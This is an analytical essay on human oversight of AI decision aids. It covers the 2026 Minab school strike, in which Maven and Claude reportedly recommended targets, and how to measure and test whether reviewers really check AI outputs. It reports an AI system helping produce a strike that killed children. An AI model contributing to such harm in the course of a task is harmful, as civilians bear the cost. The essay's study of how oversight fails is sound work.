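On the first day of the Iran campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), though other counts differ somewhat. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Just Security reports that weapons experts judged images of missile fragments to be consistent with the Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have used in the war. AP (2026) reported in July that the US government had still not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the strike.

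AI's part is much less certain. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven during the campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. This establishes that the military used Maven in the campaign, but not what it contributed to this strike.

The press accounts emphasise different failures. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame human analysts. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, but the analysts either missed this or failed to add it to the targeting database. Just Security likewise describes a preliminary military inquiry that traced the error to outdated target data, and adds that officials thought an AI fault unlikely. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of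 targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that says an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but that the note went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected.

Later reports give the software a larger role. Bloomberg's sources, as EconoTimes summarises them, said that military records still labelled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then recommended it as one of the sites for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

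These accounts are largely compatible. People left an outdated record in the database, the software turned it into a recommendation, and other people approved it without discovering the error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that such deaths have often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up that kind of error. Who made the effective decision depends on whether planners would have put the site on the first day's list without Maven, which the reports leave open. If they would have, the old record determined the outcome and Maven only passed it on.

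More time with the same file might not have saved the school. Albergotti writes that reviewers who didn't compare old and new satellite images had little reason to doubt the target. The CNN account, if correct, is more damaging, because the alerts showed people which records to check. It also fits the incentive model, since superiors immediately see the delay when someone stops to re-verify a target on the first night of a war, while ignoring the alert usually has no consequences for the person who does it.

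Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November the company was promoting its work on civilian protection.

Maven also ran Claude, Anthropic's language model. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, however, reported that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). He argued that the use did not break the company's rules in any case, because "a human made that final call, not Claude" (quoted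 by Amnesty International USA). The retired general David Petraeus also believes that a human made the call. Both are probably right that a human authorised the strike, but that person may not have had a realistic chance of noticing the school.

The Pentagon's investigation could answer some of these questions, but O'Connor wrote on 26 November 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet released the findings. Bloomberg had reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The Senate Armed Services Committee has passed a version of the annual defence bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the report is released.

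### When speed leaves more time for judgement

Faster software can give reviewers more time for each case. Suppose ten people each work eight hours and process 40 targets between them. Each target takes 90 minutes of assembling files and 30 minutes of judging whether to strike. If software cuts the assembling to six minutes, the effect on the judging depends on how the army uses the time saved.

| Use of the time saved | People | Targets | Judging time per target |
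|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 40 | 30 minutes |
| More judging | 10 | 40 | 114 minutes |
| Fewer staff | 3 | 40 | 30 minutes |
| More targets | 10 | 400 | 6 minutes |

In the second row, the same people have almost four times as long for hard questions, such as who else uses the building and whether an attack is worth the risk to those occupants. No rule about human control could add that much time unless more people were hired. Faster processing also means the evidence can be more recent when someone acts on it.

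The Minab strike is itself an argument for using more AI. A machine could compare old and new satellite images for every target on a list, search public records for schools and clinics, and pass the doubtful cases to people. Albergotti argues that a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented the strike. Speed can also save lives without rushing the decision to attack. The Washington Institute cites an American general who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

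Some targets also move. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles and drove the launchers away before American forces could respond, as Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer, recalls in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). Reviewing a strike on a mobile launcher slowly may have the same effect as refusing it. But a compound that has stood for years will still be there after another hour of checking, and commanders who want to hit it in a surprise first wave can check it before the war starts.

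The case for speed is sound if armies use the time saved to protect civilians, but the evidence suggests that they often use it in other ways. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that reviewers get very little time. Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the Minab site, and the report linked their absence partly to staff cuts. If the software had freed staff for harder questions, these specialists should have had more time. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. Other changes in the campaign could explain the increase, but the finding counts against assuming that the time saved went into protecting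 civilians.

### Caps, minimum times and protection for refusals

A cap on volume would stop an army from choosing the last row of the table. If each target needs 30 minutes of review, ten teams working around the clock can handle 480 targets a day, and 1,000 targets would need 21 teams. A cap tied to the number of reviewers is better than a fixed number, because a commander who wants more strikes can get them by adding reviewers. The cap also has to define a target, or planners will count five buildings as one. An army under attack may need to exceed the cap, and could let a senior officer authorize this for a limited time, with the reasons recorded. But a cap only gives reviewers time, and they may still approve nearly everything if they are penalized nine times as heavily for a wrong override as for a wrong approval.

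Software can easily enforce a minimum review time, but reviewers can easily get around it. If it disables the "approve" button for ten minutes, a reviewer can open ten cases at once or leave the desk. Ten minutes may also be far too long for an obvious case and too short for a hard one. An army could instead require a specific task, such as recording the date of the latest image and what has changed since the previous one. For old records, the software could block approval until someone has re-verified the target. If CNN's sources are right, the alerts before Minab included an instruction to do this, but people could carry on without doing it. Re-verifying 300 old records at an hour each would take 30 analysts ten hours, which is manageable before a planned campaign. Under pressure, some would confirm records without checking them, so a second person should re-verify a random sample.

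An army can change these incentives directly by protecting people who refuse. Suppose it promises not to punish good-faith refusals, and this lowers *K*₁ from 9 to 1. With *K*₂ still at 1, the threshold falls from 90% to 50%. Audits of approvals can lower it further. If a wrong approval carries a penalty of 20 and the chance of discovery rises from one in 20 to one in four, *K*₂ rises from 1 to 5, and the threshold falls to about 17%. Audits alone, with *K*₁ still at 9, would lower it only to 64%. Commanders' legal responsibility for unlawful strikes should also raise *K*₂, but only to the extent that they expect someone to investigate.

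Reviewers may not believe a promise not to punish refusals, since a superior can pass over a cautious officer for promotion without giving a reason. It helps to make refusing routine. A "hold" button could send a doubtful target to a separate team without requiring the reviewer to prove the system wrong, which lowers both *K*₁ and *k*. That team needs spare time, or held cases will pile up and commanders will press reviewers to stop using the button. Incentives can also make reviewers too cautious. A reviewer who answers for every wrong approval but never for delay will hold almost everything, including strikes that would have protected civilians from attack.

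In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson argues for a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause gives reviewers time that a commander can't immediately fill with more targets, and the audit makes it more likely that someone discovers a wrong approval. The main objection is that stopping a whole campaign could endanger soldiers and civilians, and an enemy could exploit the rule by placing civilians near military sites. A narrower pause would avoid much of this risk. After a strike like the one on Minab, commanders could suspend strikes only on fixed targets whose records were as old as the school's, and return each target to the list once someone had looked at a current image.

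## Measuring how much the human contributed

An army that caps its caseload and protects officers who refuse will want to know whether those officers now contribute more to its decisions. The override rate is the easiest figure to check, and it is 5% for the officer choosing hospital sites. But a low rate could equally result from rubber-stamping (approving an output without considering whether it is right) or from careful review of a good system.

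Two officers can both override 5% of a system's recommendations but correct different numbers of errors. Suppose one officer's system is wrong in five of 100 cases, and the officer overrides exactly those five. The other officer's system is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and the officer overrides five of the 100 at random. On average, the second officer corrects one error, overturns four sound recommendations and lets 19 errors through.

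High override rates are just as ambiguous. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges, mostly American, who receive a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. These judges often override the estimates. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant facts it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address is a poor predictor of misconduct.

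If an army set officers a target of overriding 10% of an AI system's recommendations, they could meet it by rejecting sound ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the cases where the human agreed with the system, to check for rubber-stamping, and requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. The audit is the better idea because an officer can paste the same reason into every form.

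### A score based on entropy

Another approach is to measure how well the human's choices can be predicted from the system's output alone. Douer and Meyer (2018) turned this into a score between 0 and 1 in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They call the score "responsibility", by which they mean the human's causal contribution, not blame.

The score uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is before we learn it. If a choice *X* takes each possible value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

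*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A choice that is "yes" half the time has an entropy of one bit, like a fair coin. If it is "yes" 90% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it is always "yes", the entropy is zero. The conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty about the human's choice *X* that remains once we know the system's output *Y*. The score is the fraction that remains:

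score = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

The score is 1 if knowing the output doesn't help us predict what the human will choose, and 0 if it lets us predict the choice with certainty.

Suppose a system says yes to half of all proposed strikes, and an officer matches its answer 95% of the time, whichever answer it gives. The officer also says yes half the time, so *H*(*X*) is one bit. Once we know the system's answer, the remaining uncertainty is

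0.95 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

If the officer matches the system 95% of the time, the score is 0.29. If the officer matches it 99% of the time, the score is 0.08. At 0.29, the officer departed from the system in only five cases in 100, so the score doesn't mean that the officer decided 29 of them.

Analysts can also calculate *H*(*X*|*Y*) from the joint entropy of the two answers, using the formula *H*(*X*|*Y*) = *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*). In the 95% case this is 1.29 − 1 = 0.29. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019, preprint) misprints the last term as *H*(*X*). The mistake doesn't change the result here, because *H*(*X*) and *H*(*Y*) are both one bit, but it gives a wrong score whenever they differ.

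### Predictions and laboratory results

Douer and Meyer first applied the score to an imaginary weapon system in which one object in five is a target. A machine and a human each classify an object as a target or not, using different evidence, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature. The human sees the machine's classification before making the final choice, knows how reliable the machine is, and acts rationally.

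The human's score depends mainly on whether the human or the machine is better at telling targets from other objects, measured by the sensitivity *d′* from signal detection theory. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, the score falls below 0.2, and if it is more than three times as sensitive, the score is close to zero. If both are equally good, the score is between 0.4 and 0.6, and if both are equally poor, between 0.6 and 0.8. The score is the same whether the machine waits for approval or goes ahead unless the human stops it, because the model ignores time pressure.

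The hypothetical operator in this model is right to defer to a better machine, so a low score is not a sign of laziness. The score rises if the operator and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the score rises from under 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5 once the operator's and designers' thresholds for calling something a target differ by more than a factor of ten.

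Douer and Meyer then tested the model on students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory inspectors. In each trial, a student accepted or rejected a rectangle, knowing that defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed the system's classification. By changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, the researchers made some students "weaker", with about 69% accuracy alone, and others "stronger", with about 87%. The systems had the same two accuracy levels. In the first experiment, 60 students did 100 trials with each system, including 50 practice trials at the start. In the second, 30 weaker students used two strong systems. One was set to weigh mistakes as the students did, and the other was set so cautiously that it flagged nearly every defective item and 65% of the good ones.

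| Experiment | Student | System | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Weaker | Weaker | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| First | Weaker | Stronger | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| First | Stronger | Weaker | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| First | Stronger | Stronger | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Second | Weaker | Stronger | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Second | Weaker | Stronger, very cautious | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The predictions were roughly right except when weaker students used a strong system set to the same priorities as theirs. Those students contributed almost four times as much as the model predicted, and the result recurred in the second experiment. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence. In the first experiment, the students and the strong system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so the students would have done better to copy the light. A higher human contribution went with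 worse decisions here, which matters for anyone using the score to judge oversight.

### Cases the score gets wrong

The score counts any departure from the advice as a human contribution, whatever the reason. An officer who rolls a 20-sided die for each strike and reverses the system's answer whenever the die lands on 1 would match the system 95% of the time and score 0.29. An officer who studies every file and reverses five real errors in 100 would get the same score.

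The score can also understate the human's role, which is a more serious failure. Suppose an officer never looks at the advice, investigates each case alone and always reaches the correct answer. This officer scores 0.08 if the system is right 99% of the time, and zero if it is always right, even though removing the system would not change any decision. These low scores are consistent with Douer and Meyer's definition, which counts only the human's *unique* contribution. But the score can't distinguish an officer who obeys the system from one who independently agrees with it.

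The score also depends on how the analyst records the output. In the hospital example, the software always marks a site, and the officer approves it in 95 of 100 cases. If the log records only "recommended" and then "approved" or "refused", *Y* never varies, so it removes no uncertainty and the officer scores 1. If the log records which of five screen positions the software marked and which one the officer chose, the officer scores about 0.17, assuming that the software marks all five positions equally often and that the officer's departures from the mark are spread evenly over the other four.

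The score doesn't count sites that the software has discarded. An officer who ignores the mark and chooses freely among the five remaining sites scores 1, although the software has ruled out 195. An analyst could correct for this by treating the shortlist as the system's output and counting the choice as one out of 200. If the same 200 sites came up every time, and the officer were equally likely to end up with any of them, the score would be log₂ 5 / log₂ 200, or 0.30. This correction requires a record of every discarded site.

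Averages can also hide a change over time. An officer who matches the system in 45 of the first 50 cases and in all of the next 50 has an overall match rate of 95% and a score of 0.29. The score is 0.47 for the first half and zero for the second. Douer and Meyer's formula assumes stable behaviour, so they recommend applying it only to periods in which behaviour has stabilised.

### Changing or hiding the advice

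All these problems come from observing choices without intervening. An army can instead change the advice in exercises, where the decisions aren't carried out. For each case, it can choose at random whether to leave the "recommended" mark on the software's top site, remove it, or move it to an adequate but worse site.

The three imaginary officers in the table below look identical as long as nobody changes the mark. The middle columns show how often, in 100 cases, each officer picks the site the software really ranks highest. The last column shows what happens in 20 further cases when the mark is on a plainly unsuitable site.

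| Officer | Mark on top site | No mark | Mark on another site | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the mark | 95 | 20 | 1 | 1 of 20 |
| Checks only the marked site | 95 | 70 | 40 | 12 of 20 |
| Compares all five sites | 95 | 95 | 95 | 19 of 20 |

When the mark is moved, the first officer chooses the top site 94 fewer times, the second chooses it 55 fewer times, and the third chooses it just as often. A log of ordinary cases would show a 5% override rate for all three.

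A court in Dane County, Wisconsin, has run a test of this kind on real cases. At a first hearing, a judge there decides whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. A formula recommends one or the other based on factors including the person's age and criminal history. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases from a trial that computed a recommendation in every case but showed it to the judge in only a randomly chosen half.

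The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where it was visible and 69.9% of cases where it was hidden. Seeing the advice therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way, so the 75.5% rate alone would overstate the formula's influence. The 5.6-point increase is a net figure, so the advice may have changed more decisions if it also pushed the judge away from the recommendation in some cases.

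The published counts also allow a check on the entropy score. When the advice was hidden, it couldn't have influenced the judge, so the true human share was 1, but the score is 0.91. The 0.09 gap comes from agreement that would have happened anyway, probably because the judge and the formula both used criminal records. With visible advice the score is 0.83, so about half of the apparent loss of human contribution comes from such agreement, not from the advice.

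Researchers can compare choices without knowing which were right. This is useful in a courtroom, because nobody learns how a person who had to post bail would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate the difference in error rates between cases with and without the advice, because the judge saw it in randomly chosen cases. They found no significant improvement from the advice.

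### When people get used to the system

How a person chooses without an AI system's advice may depend on how long they have been using it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They define four separate effects on outcomes such as patients' health, and the same comparisons work for choices.

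Suppose officers who have never used the software pick its top site in 70 of 100 cases. Officers seeing the mark for the first time pick it in 80, and officers who have used the software for six months pick it in 95. The immediate effect is 10 cases and habit adds another 15, for a total of 25. If the army then hides the mark from the experienced officers, they pick the top site in only 60 cases because they are out of practice at comparing sites. That is 10 fewer than the officers who never had the software, a difference Wang and Baiocchi call a "skilling effect".

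If an army's only test were to hide the mark occasionally from experienced officers, it would compare 95 with 60 and estimate the software's influence at 35. The effect of introducing the software is actually 25, and the other 10 is lost skill. To separate the two, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some people to get the advice throughout, others to get none, and the rest to start or stop getting it at different times.

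Deference can fall as well as rise as people get used to a system. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study of sentencing in Virginia in which the algorithm's influence declined over time. People may also start to ignore a system that raises too many false alarms. A single test soon after installation is therefore weak evidence of how much people will defer a year later.

### Planting errors

Randomised advice shows how far people follow a system, but an organisation also needs to know whether they stop it when it is wrong. Testers can measure this by planting errors, because they then know how many there are to catch. *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a trial of the medical model AMIE, relied on errors that reviewers reported. General cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses, and the trial found that cardiologists overseeing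 the model usually identified such errors. That is encouraging, but the 6.5% leaves out any fabrications that nobody noticed.

A test of human reviewers must count false alarms as well as caught errors. Suppose a test has 200 cases, 20 of them with planted errors. One officer stops 16 of the bad cases and nine of the 180 good ones. A second stops half of the bad cases and half of the good ones, and a third stops everything. The third officer catches every error but is useless as a reviewer. Sensitivity (*d′*), which measures how well a reviewer distinguishes bad cases from good ones, is about 2.5 for the first officer and zero for the second. The same counts can be used to estimate each officer's threshold for accepting the system's answer. Benk and Miller found that this threshold could move without any change in accuracy.

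The result depends on how often the errors appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the mammogram study's figures directly to practice, because the study included many wrong suggestions. If a real system errs once in 200 cases, a realistic test with 20 errors needs 4,000 cases, or 200 hours of work at three minutes per case. Testers can save time by planting errors more often, but that makes reviewers more alert than they are on an ordinary day.

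Language models may make test cases cheaper to produce. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested doctors' reliance on AI with synthetic breast-imaging cases, and recommends such simulations as a safe check before hospitals use a system on patients. But the cases were written descriptions, so the doctors did not have to find anything in an image.

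*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to learn from the errors that people miss. They argue that monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the reviewer must also be able to act, and an intervention must be feasible at that moment. An army could test its reviewers by planting an old target record for a building that has since become a school. If the current satellite image isn't on the screen, training the reviewers won't help. If the image is there but they overlook the new playground, better training or a clearer display might help. If they notice the playground but approve the strike anyway, the army should look at the incentives it gives them.

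*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such tests with checklists. A checklist might record whether the reviewer has had training and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap, but an organisation can pass even if its reviewers catch no errors. Tests are expensive, need people who know how to run experiments, and may need repeating when the software or the staff change. They also need a right answer. A wrong address is easy to plant, but testers have to agree on what counts as unfair before they can plant an unfair hiring decision. The sensible compromise is to use a checklist everywhere and save the tests for systems whose errors do the most harm or whose checklist results are unclear.

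### Records and access

The measures differ in what they demand from the organisation.

| Measure | Records | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Each recommendation and the human's choice | The ordinary log |
| Entropy score | The same, for many comparable cases, with every option considered | A log that includes discarded options |
| Randomised advice | The advice in every case, even when hidden | Control over what reviewers see |
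| Planted errors | The right answer, every catch and every false alarm | Control over the output, and a way to stop its effects |

An auditor who has only the log can calculate the first two, although small numbers make the score very uncertain. With 100 yes-or-no cases and five departures, the true score could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.51. The other two measures need the organisation's cooperation. A regulator or court reviewing a past decision usually can't go back and change the advice, so it has to rely on any such tests the organisation ran beforehand.

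For randomised tests, the system must keep producing advice even when nobody sees it, which Wang and Baiocchi call silent deployment. The log should also record who saw which advice and when, or later analysts may mistake a hidden recommendation for one the officer rejected.

Even a well-run exercise may not resemble the job. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks with proxy measures. An officer in an exercise knows that no one will die if the answer is wrong, and has no commander pressing for a quick decision. A good result shows that the officer can catch errors, but not that they will do so at work. A bad result is more informative, because someone who misses errors in an exercise is unlikely to catch them under the pressure of a real operation.

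### Decisions too rare to count

None of these frequencies exists for a decision to use nuclear weapons in response to a warning. A single case, such as Petrov's false alarm in 1983, gives an override rate of 100%, which means almost nothing, and is not enough to calculate the entropy.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept this limit and propose two other measures for single events. The first compares probability estimates. In their example, a system's report of a signal implies, on its own, a 72% chance that the signal is real. The human's own observation alone implies 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. Because 8% is much closer to the human's figure than to the system's, the human's evidence gets about 79% of the credit. The second measures how reasonable the action was, given the 8% chance. With the payoffs in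 the example, ignoring the system was the best choice, even though the signal turned out to be real.

These measures separate a bad decision from bad luck, but they assume we know how often the system is right, and nobody knew that about Petrov's new satellites. The first measure also describes how an ideally rational person would have combined the evidence, which may not be what the real person did. The second depends on the units the analyst uses for the payoffs. An action one unit short of the best gets a rating of 37%, but if the analyst multiplies all the payoffs by ten, its rating drops to less than 0.01%.

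Exercises can supply only some of the missing data. If a leader correctly rejects all 20 false alarms in 20 drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 drills without a mistake. National leaders are unlikely to do that many, and a successor would have to start again. Testers can gather far more data on the staff who assess warnings every day, for instance by planting a realistic training tape and seeing who checks evidence other than the sensor data. That would show how well the staff protect a leader from false alarms, but not how the leader would respond to one that got past them.

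An examiner assessing the leader's own decision has to inspect the conditions for making it instead of counting choices. The list from Gaube and colleagues is a reasonable place to start. The examiner can find out whether the leader would have any source other than the warning system, how many minutes would remain to consult it, and whether an order to wait would reach the forces in time.

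## Legal tests for when advice counts as a decision

Neither a rejected job applicant nor a court can rerun a hiring process without the software's ranking to see whether the result would change, so legislators and judges have written tests based on what people can find out about ordinary cases. Some tests depend on how heavily a person relied on the software's output, some on whether a human was genuinely involved, and some on whether the output influenced the result. If the software counts as having made the decision, the organisation may have to tell people about it, explain the result, offer a human review or stop using the software.

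These laws protect individuals, so they don't cover hospital sites. To compare the tests, suppose the officer now recruits staff for a company with 100 vacancies, each with 200 applicants. For each vacancy, the software picks five applicants, ranks them, marks one "recommended" and writes a short summary of each. The officer has three minutes to choose, always appoints one of the five, and appoints the recommended applicant for 95 of the 100 vacancies.

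### Relying on a score

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a company that only sells credit scores can itself make such decisions, even though its customers take the last step.

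SCHUFA is a private German company that uses statistics to predict how likely a person is to repay a loan, and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that its customers made the decisions.

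The CJEU held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. On the score's effect, it relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This is close to the difference-making account of deciding, because it counts the step that settled the outcome as a decision, even though the bank formally refused the loan.

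The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the bank could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

The ruling has serious consequences for companies that sell scores because the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. A solely automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

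Whether a lender follows a score "in almost all cases" depends on which cases are counted. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank, and 200 of them have poor scores. The bank refuses 196 of those 200 and approves 600 of the other 800. It has followed the score in 796 cases, or about 80%, which suggests moderate reliance. But counting only the poor scores, as the German court did, shows that the bank refused 98% of those applicants. They had almost no chance, while people with good scores still had to satisfy the bank on other grounds.

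Even a refusal rate of 98% doesn't prove that the score caused the refusals. If the bank would have refused 190 of the 200 based on its own records, the score added only six refusals. The Dane County judge agreed with the bail formula in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. The CJEU did not have to separate reliance from independent agreement, because the question it was asked already assumed that the lender drew strongly on the score. A court that has to establish reliance would need to know what else the lender looked at.

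In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the judgment but points out that the same score can be a decision when one bank treats it as the only criterion and not when another treats it as one factor among several. The agency has to inform people before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each customer will use the score. This is even harder because employers and insurers use credit scores too. Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, and cites an American law that requires agencies to disclose scores to consumers regardless of how they are used.

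That solution would remove the uncertainty, but under Article 22 it would also extend a prohibition to scores that lenders barely use. The American law only requires disclosure, so it can cover all of them without that problem.

The CJEU returned to automated credit checks in February 2025, in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated assessment of the customer's creditworthiness. The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling strengthened the right to an explanation but did not change how heavily a score must be relied on to count as a decision.

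Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed their position in October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The 2023 test applies until those negotiations produce a new law.

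### Whether a human was involved

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. Under Article 22A, in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The UK restricts such decisions less than the EU does. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them put their case, and allow them to contest the result and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

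In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO explains how it interprets the new test. The reviewer should examine the decision while the review can still change the outcome. They should have the authority to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough.

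The ICO's guidance on automated decision-making is still a draft. Its *ADM Guidance Consultation* (2026) closed on 29 May 2026, and the new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, the regulator still called its guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming". Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the regulator must also write a statutory code of practice, which it will take into account when enforcing the law.

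According to the draft, designing or building a system does not count as involvement in its later decisions. But the ICO accepts that software sometimes only carries out a decision a human has already made. Its example is a business that decides which payment cards to accept and lets a machine reject the others.

The two positions are compatible, though the line between them can be hard to find. A company that rejects everyone without a driving licence has made that decision itself. A company that uses a learned model to score CVs and rejects everyone below 70 has also set a rule in advance, but the model still evaluates each applicant, so the rejections count as automated. A formula that gives two points for each year of experience and five for a certificate, with a cut-off of 20, falls between these cases. A person chose every number in it, and anyone can check the sum. But it also combines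 several facts into a conclusion about an applicant's suitability, which looks much more like evaluation than rejecting a type of card does.

If 90 of the 195 missing applicants lacked a required licence and the other 105 got low scores from a machine-learning model, then under the UK test the company would probably count as having rejected the 90 and the software as having rejected the 105. The applicants would not know which had rejected them unless someone told them the reason.

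In another example from the draft, an automated clocking-in system repeatedly records an employee as late, and a personnel manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO regards this as a decision with meaningful human involvement. That seems right if the manager considers whether the trains were on strike or the clock was faulty. A manager who issues 50 such warnings in ten minutes has also looked at the data, but could hardly meet the ICO's criteria.

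California's privacy regulator has adopted a similar test. Its rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then give notice, provide information about the logic on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out.

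An earlier Californian draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by supplying a key factor in it. The regulator removed this part in 2025 after businesses objected to the draft's breadth. When the officer is diligent, the final rules do not cover the choice among the five, but the earlier draft would still have covered the "recommended" mark.

Both tests require evidence about what reviewers actually do. Under either test, the appointments would count as automated if the officer follows the mark and as human if the officer compares all five applicants. An officer who checks only the marked applicant is a borderline case. The log doesn't show which of these an officer did, so an employer would have to test the officers or watch them work to know which rules apply to it.

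### Influence on the outcome

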